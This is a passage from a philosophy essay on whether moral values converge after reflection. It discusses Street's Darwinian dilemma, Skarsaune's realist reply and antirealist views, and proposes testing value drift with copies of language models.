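In both versions, minds that start close together move apart at first, so we would learn little from seeing like-minded people disagree after a few years of thought. We would learn much more from minds that start far apart. A good study would recruit people on opposing sides of a moral question, agree with them on the relevant facts, let them answer in private, and follow them for years. If their disagreement shrank only as they corrected factual errors, and then stopped shrinking, Moorhouse and MacAskill's view would be more plausible.

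Language models would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can copy them. They could give identical copies the same arguments in different orders and measure how far the copies' values diverge, to estimate how much of the outcome of reflection is random. Copies trained towards opposed values would show whether anything draws minds together, though the cause might only be their shared training text. If the effects of order faded with longer reflection and the opposed copies converged, that would support the view that reflection removes errors. If copies settled early on different values and kept them, that would support drift.

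### From agreement to moral truth

Even if minds converged and still agreed after long reflection, they might not have discovered what is good. Street (2006) gives a reason for caution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, which argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values or would value after reflection.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value. It gave our ancestors basic tendencies, such as feeling drawn to protect their young, and our considered judgements grew out of these. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. Our moral judgements would then be quite different, much as Darwin supposed in the case of the bees.

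A realist has to explain how selection's influence on our values relates to the moral facts. If the two are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. In Street's view, reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, which selection has also shaped.

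The realist can instead say that selection helped our ancestors to perceive moral facts. Street replies that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street considers this explanation better because it is simpler and also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. It is also hard to see how perceiving a moral fact could have helped anyone survive in the way that perceiving a predator could.

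The argument weakens the step from agreement to truth, though it doesn't refute realism, because a realist could accept that we know very little about what is good. If selection favours care for offspring on every planet, then a thousand independently evolved species will value it whether or not there are moral facts. Their agreement would therefore be little evidence for moral facts, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Independent origins rule out a shared ancestor, but the same bias could still affect every species.

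The same difficulty affects one of Bostrom's reasons for deferring to the cosmic host, that its members would probably know more about morality than we do. If they evolved, selection shaped their values too, and if they are machines, somebody's values or training process did.

It also affects a bolder claim about language models. *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, discusses whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a category that many different learners would find useful, as "tree" probably is. In it, the AI researcher known as davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. But models that learned from human writing might all discover the same category because human values really do have a common pattern, which selection could have produced. The models would then have discovered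 something real about humans.

### A realist reply

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues that selection could have led us to moral truths without our ancestors perceiving any. Selection made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, sex, status and the welfare of our children, and we came to judge these things good because we enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for the one who feels it, and pain usually bad, then many of those judgements are true, because the pleasure that leads us to judge these things good also makes them good.

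The obvious weak point is the assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, since selection might have led us to believe it even if it were false. Skarsaune accepts that if it is false, most of our beliefs about value are false too, and thinks a realist should be willing to say so. David Enoch gives a similar argument from the assumption that survival is good. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) instead defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the main objections to it.

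Skarsaune's reply does not require values to converge. An alien that enjoyed solitude and a human who enjoyed company would both be right about what was good for them. His assumption also concerns only what is good for the individual who feels the pleasure. It gives a contented lion no reason to care about the cubs it kills, so it leaves out most of the values people hope other minds would share.

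Agreement would be better evidence for moral facts if selection did not explain it. Suppose that several species, as different as Street's imagined lions and intelligent social insects, all came to care about strangers who could never repay them, and did so only after long reflection. Street could say that each species had reasoned from values distorted by selection, but selection would have distorted them in different directions, so their agreement would be surprising. An opponent of realism could still explain it, for example by arguing that reasoning consistently leads any reasoner towards impartiality, and the number of species that agreed would not be enough to decide between the two explanations.

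Persistent disagreement would not refute realism either. Realists can say that many minds are mistaken, and Street herself describes how that could have happened. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the correct moral view might strike most people as very strange. People might then learn it and not care, or avoid learning it for fear it would move them to act against their own interests. Disagreement would still be a problem for some realists, because if minds with the same information reasoned equally well and reached different moral views, reasoning would not be a reliable way to find the moral facts, even if they existed.

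People who reject moral realism can also expect values to converge. Most humans are disgusted by rotting meat because eating it made our ancestors ill, which doesn't require the meat to be disgusting in itself. Vultures can digest it and have no such reaction. Values might likewise converge because minds faced similar pressures, or because similar minds reason alike. Cotton-Barratt argues for convergence without assuming that realism is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that *close* convergence is less likely without moral facts, because nothing would then fix the free parameters.

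Convergence would still matter on the kind of antirealist view that Street describes, in which what is good for a creature to do depends on what it would value after reflection. If humans and aliens would end up valuing the same things, those things would be good by the standards of both. If they would not, neither would be wrong by any further standard. Intelligent lions that reasoned flawlessly and still approved of killing cubs, for example, would not be mistaken.
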